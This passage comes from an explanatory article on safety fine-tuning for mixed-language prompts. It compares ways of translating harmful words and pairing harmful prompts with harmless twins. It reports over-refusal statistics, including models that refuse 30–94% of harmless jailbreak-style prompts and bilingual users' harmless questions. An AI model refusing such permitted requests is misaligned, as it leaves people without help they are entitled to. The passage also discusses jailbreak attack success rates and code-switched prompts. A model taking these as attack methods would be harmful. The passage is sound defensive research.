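The mixed prompts would push the model toward refusal about a seventh as strongly as the translated prompts, and a third of that effect would come from prompts the model already refuses because of the English in them. The probabilities behind these figures are invented and deliberately extreme. If a model already refuses most translated prompts, it would learn little from either dataset.

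The counterargument is the original reason for random replacement. *CoSDA-ML* predicted that when a foreign word appears in the same context as the English word it replaces, the model would come to represent the two similarly. A prompt with one harmful word in English and the other in Swahili might therefore teach the model something about the Swahili word. This seems plausible, but the model can refuse correctly from the English word alone, so it has little need to learn the Swahili one.

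The Bengali results are consistent with this problem. The mixed prompts kept most of the Bengali words, and the guard model trained on them transferred fairly well to full Bengali. By the same reasoning, a model trained on prompts that keep most of their English words would learn mainly from the English.

### Replacing the harmful words on purpose

A developer can avoid this problem by always translating the words that make a prompt harmful. The model then has to understand the foreign words in every prompt, even though most of the sentence is still in English. In the invented example above, the push towards refusal would rise from 131 to 950, the same as for full translation.

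Choosing the harmful words for translation leads to more translation errors in them than random replacement does, because random replacement often leaves them in English. The developer also has to find the harmful words in every prompt before translating them.

Targeted replacement creates another problem if the harmless training prompts are all in English. The foreign words appear only in prompts that call for a refusal, so a model can get every training example right by refusing whenever it sees a foreign word in an English sentence. Such a model would score well on a test of harmful mixed-language prompts, but it would also refuse harmless mixed-language questions from bilingual users.

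The solution is to pair each harmful mixed prompt with a harmless one that has the same frame but a harmless phrase in the same foreign language. For example, "How do I kill un proceso de Python?" could be paired with a prompt that replaces the Python process with the Spanish for a person. Only half of the mixed prompts would then call for a refusal, and the model would have to rely on the Spanish phrase to tell which ones.

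Harmless mixed-language prompts on unrelated topics would help less. A model could learn to answer mixed-language questions about shopping and refuse all others, much as the Bengali guard model could recognize product complaints by their topic.

Each harmful prompt and its harmless twin should also match in the language of the response and in the language and length of the foreign phrase. If the refusals are in Spanish and the helpful answers in English, the model may learn to connect Spanish with refusing. If most of the harmful phrases are in Yoruba and most of the harmless ones in French, it may learn to refuse prompts containing Yoruba. If the harmful phrases are long and the harmless ones short, it could learn to refuse prompts with a lot of foreign text.

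Twins roughly double the number of phrases to translate, but they make the harm-bearing span easier to find. A developer who already has good English pairs can compare them to find the span, as in *Minionese*, without using several language models to mark it.

No experiment seems to have tested adding harmless counterparts to the harmful prompts in mixed-language training, but *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested a similar idea with jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text meant to defeat refusal. The researchers fine-tuned models with 8 billion and 3 billion parameters on these prompts, then repeated the training with an equal number of harmless prompts in the same style added. The ranges below cover different ways of choosing the harmful prompts, and those in the middle column also cover two test sets.

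| Model and training data | ASR on jailbreak prompts | Refusal of harmless jailbreak-style prompts | Refusal of plain harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, harmful only | 2.1–3.1% | 74–84% | 32–36% |
| 8B, harmful and harmless | 5.1–7.9% | 30–51% | 14–17% |
| 3B, harmful only | 0.9–1.1% | 90–94% | 44–55% |
| 3B, harmful and harmless | 3.4–6.8% | 52–72% | 14–19% |

The models trained only on harmful prompts had largely learned to refuse prompts because of their style. Adding harmless prompts in that style greatly reduced over-refusal, but the attack success rate rose by 2 to 6 points. Foreign words could become a cue for refusal in the same way, and adding harmless mixed-language prompts would probably weaken that cue.

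Harmless prompts in the training data might not remove over-refusal, though. Even with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the 8B model refused 30% to 51% of the harmless jailbreak-style ones. Over-refusal also often rose in the experiments by Neuwinger and colleagues, despite the harmless examples in their training data. The harmless prompts in the jailbreak experiment shared only a style with the harmful ones, so harmless twins that differ from harmful prompts in a single phrase might work better. But a model that can't understand that phrase still can't tell the two apart.
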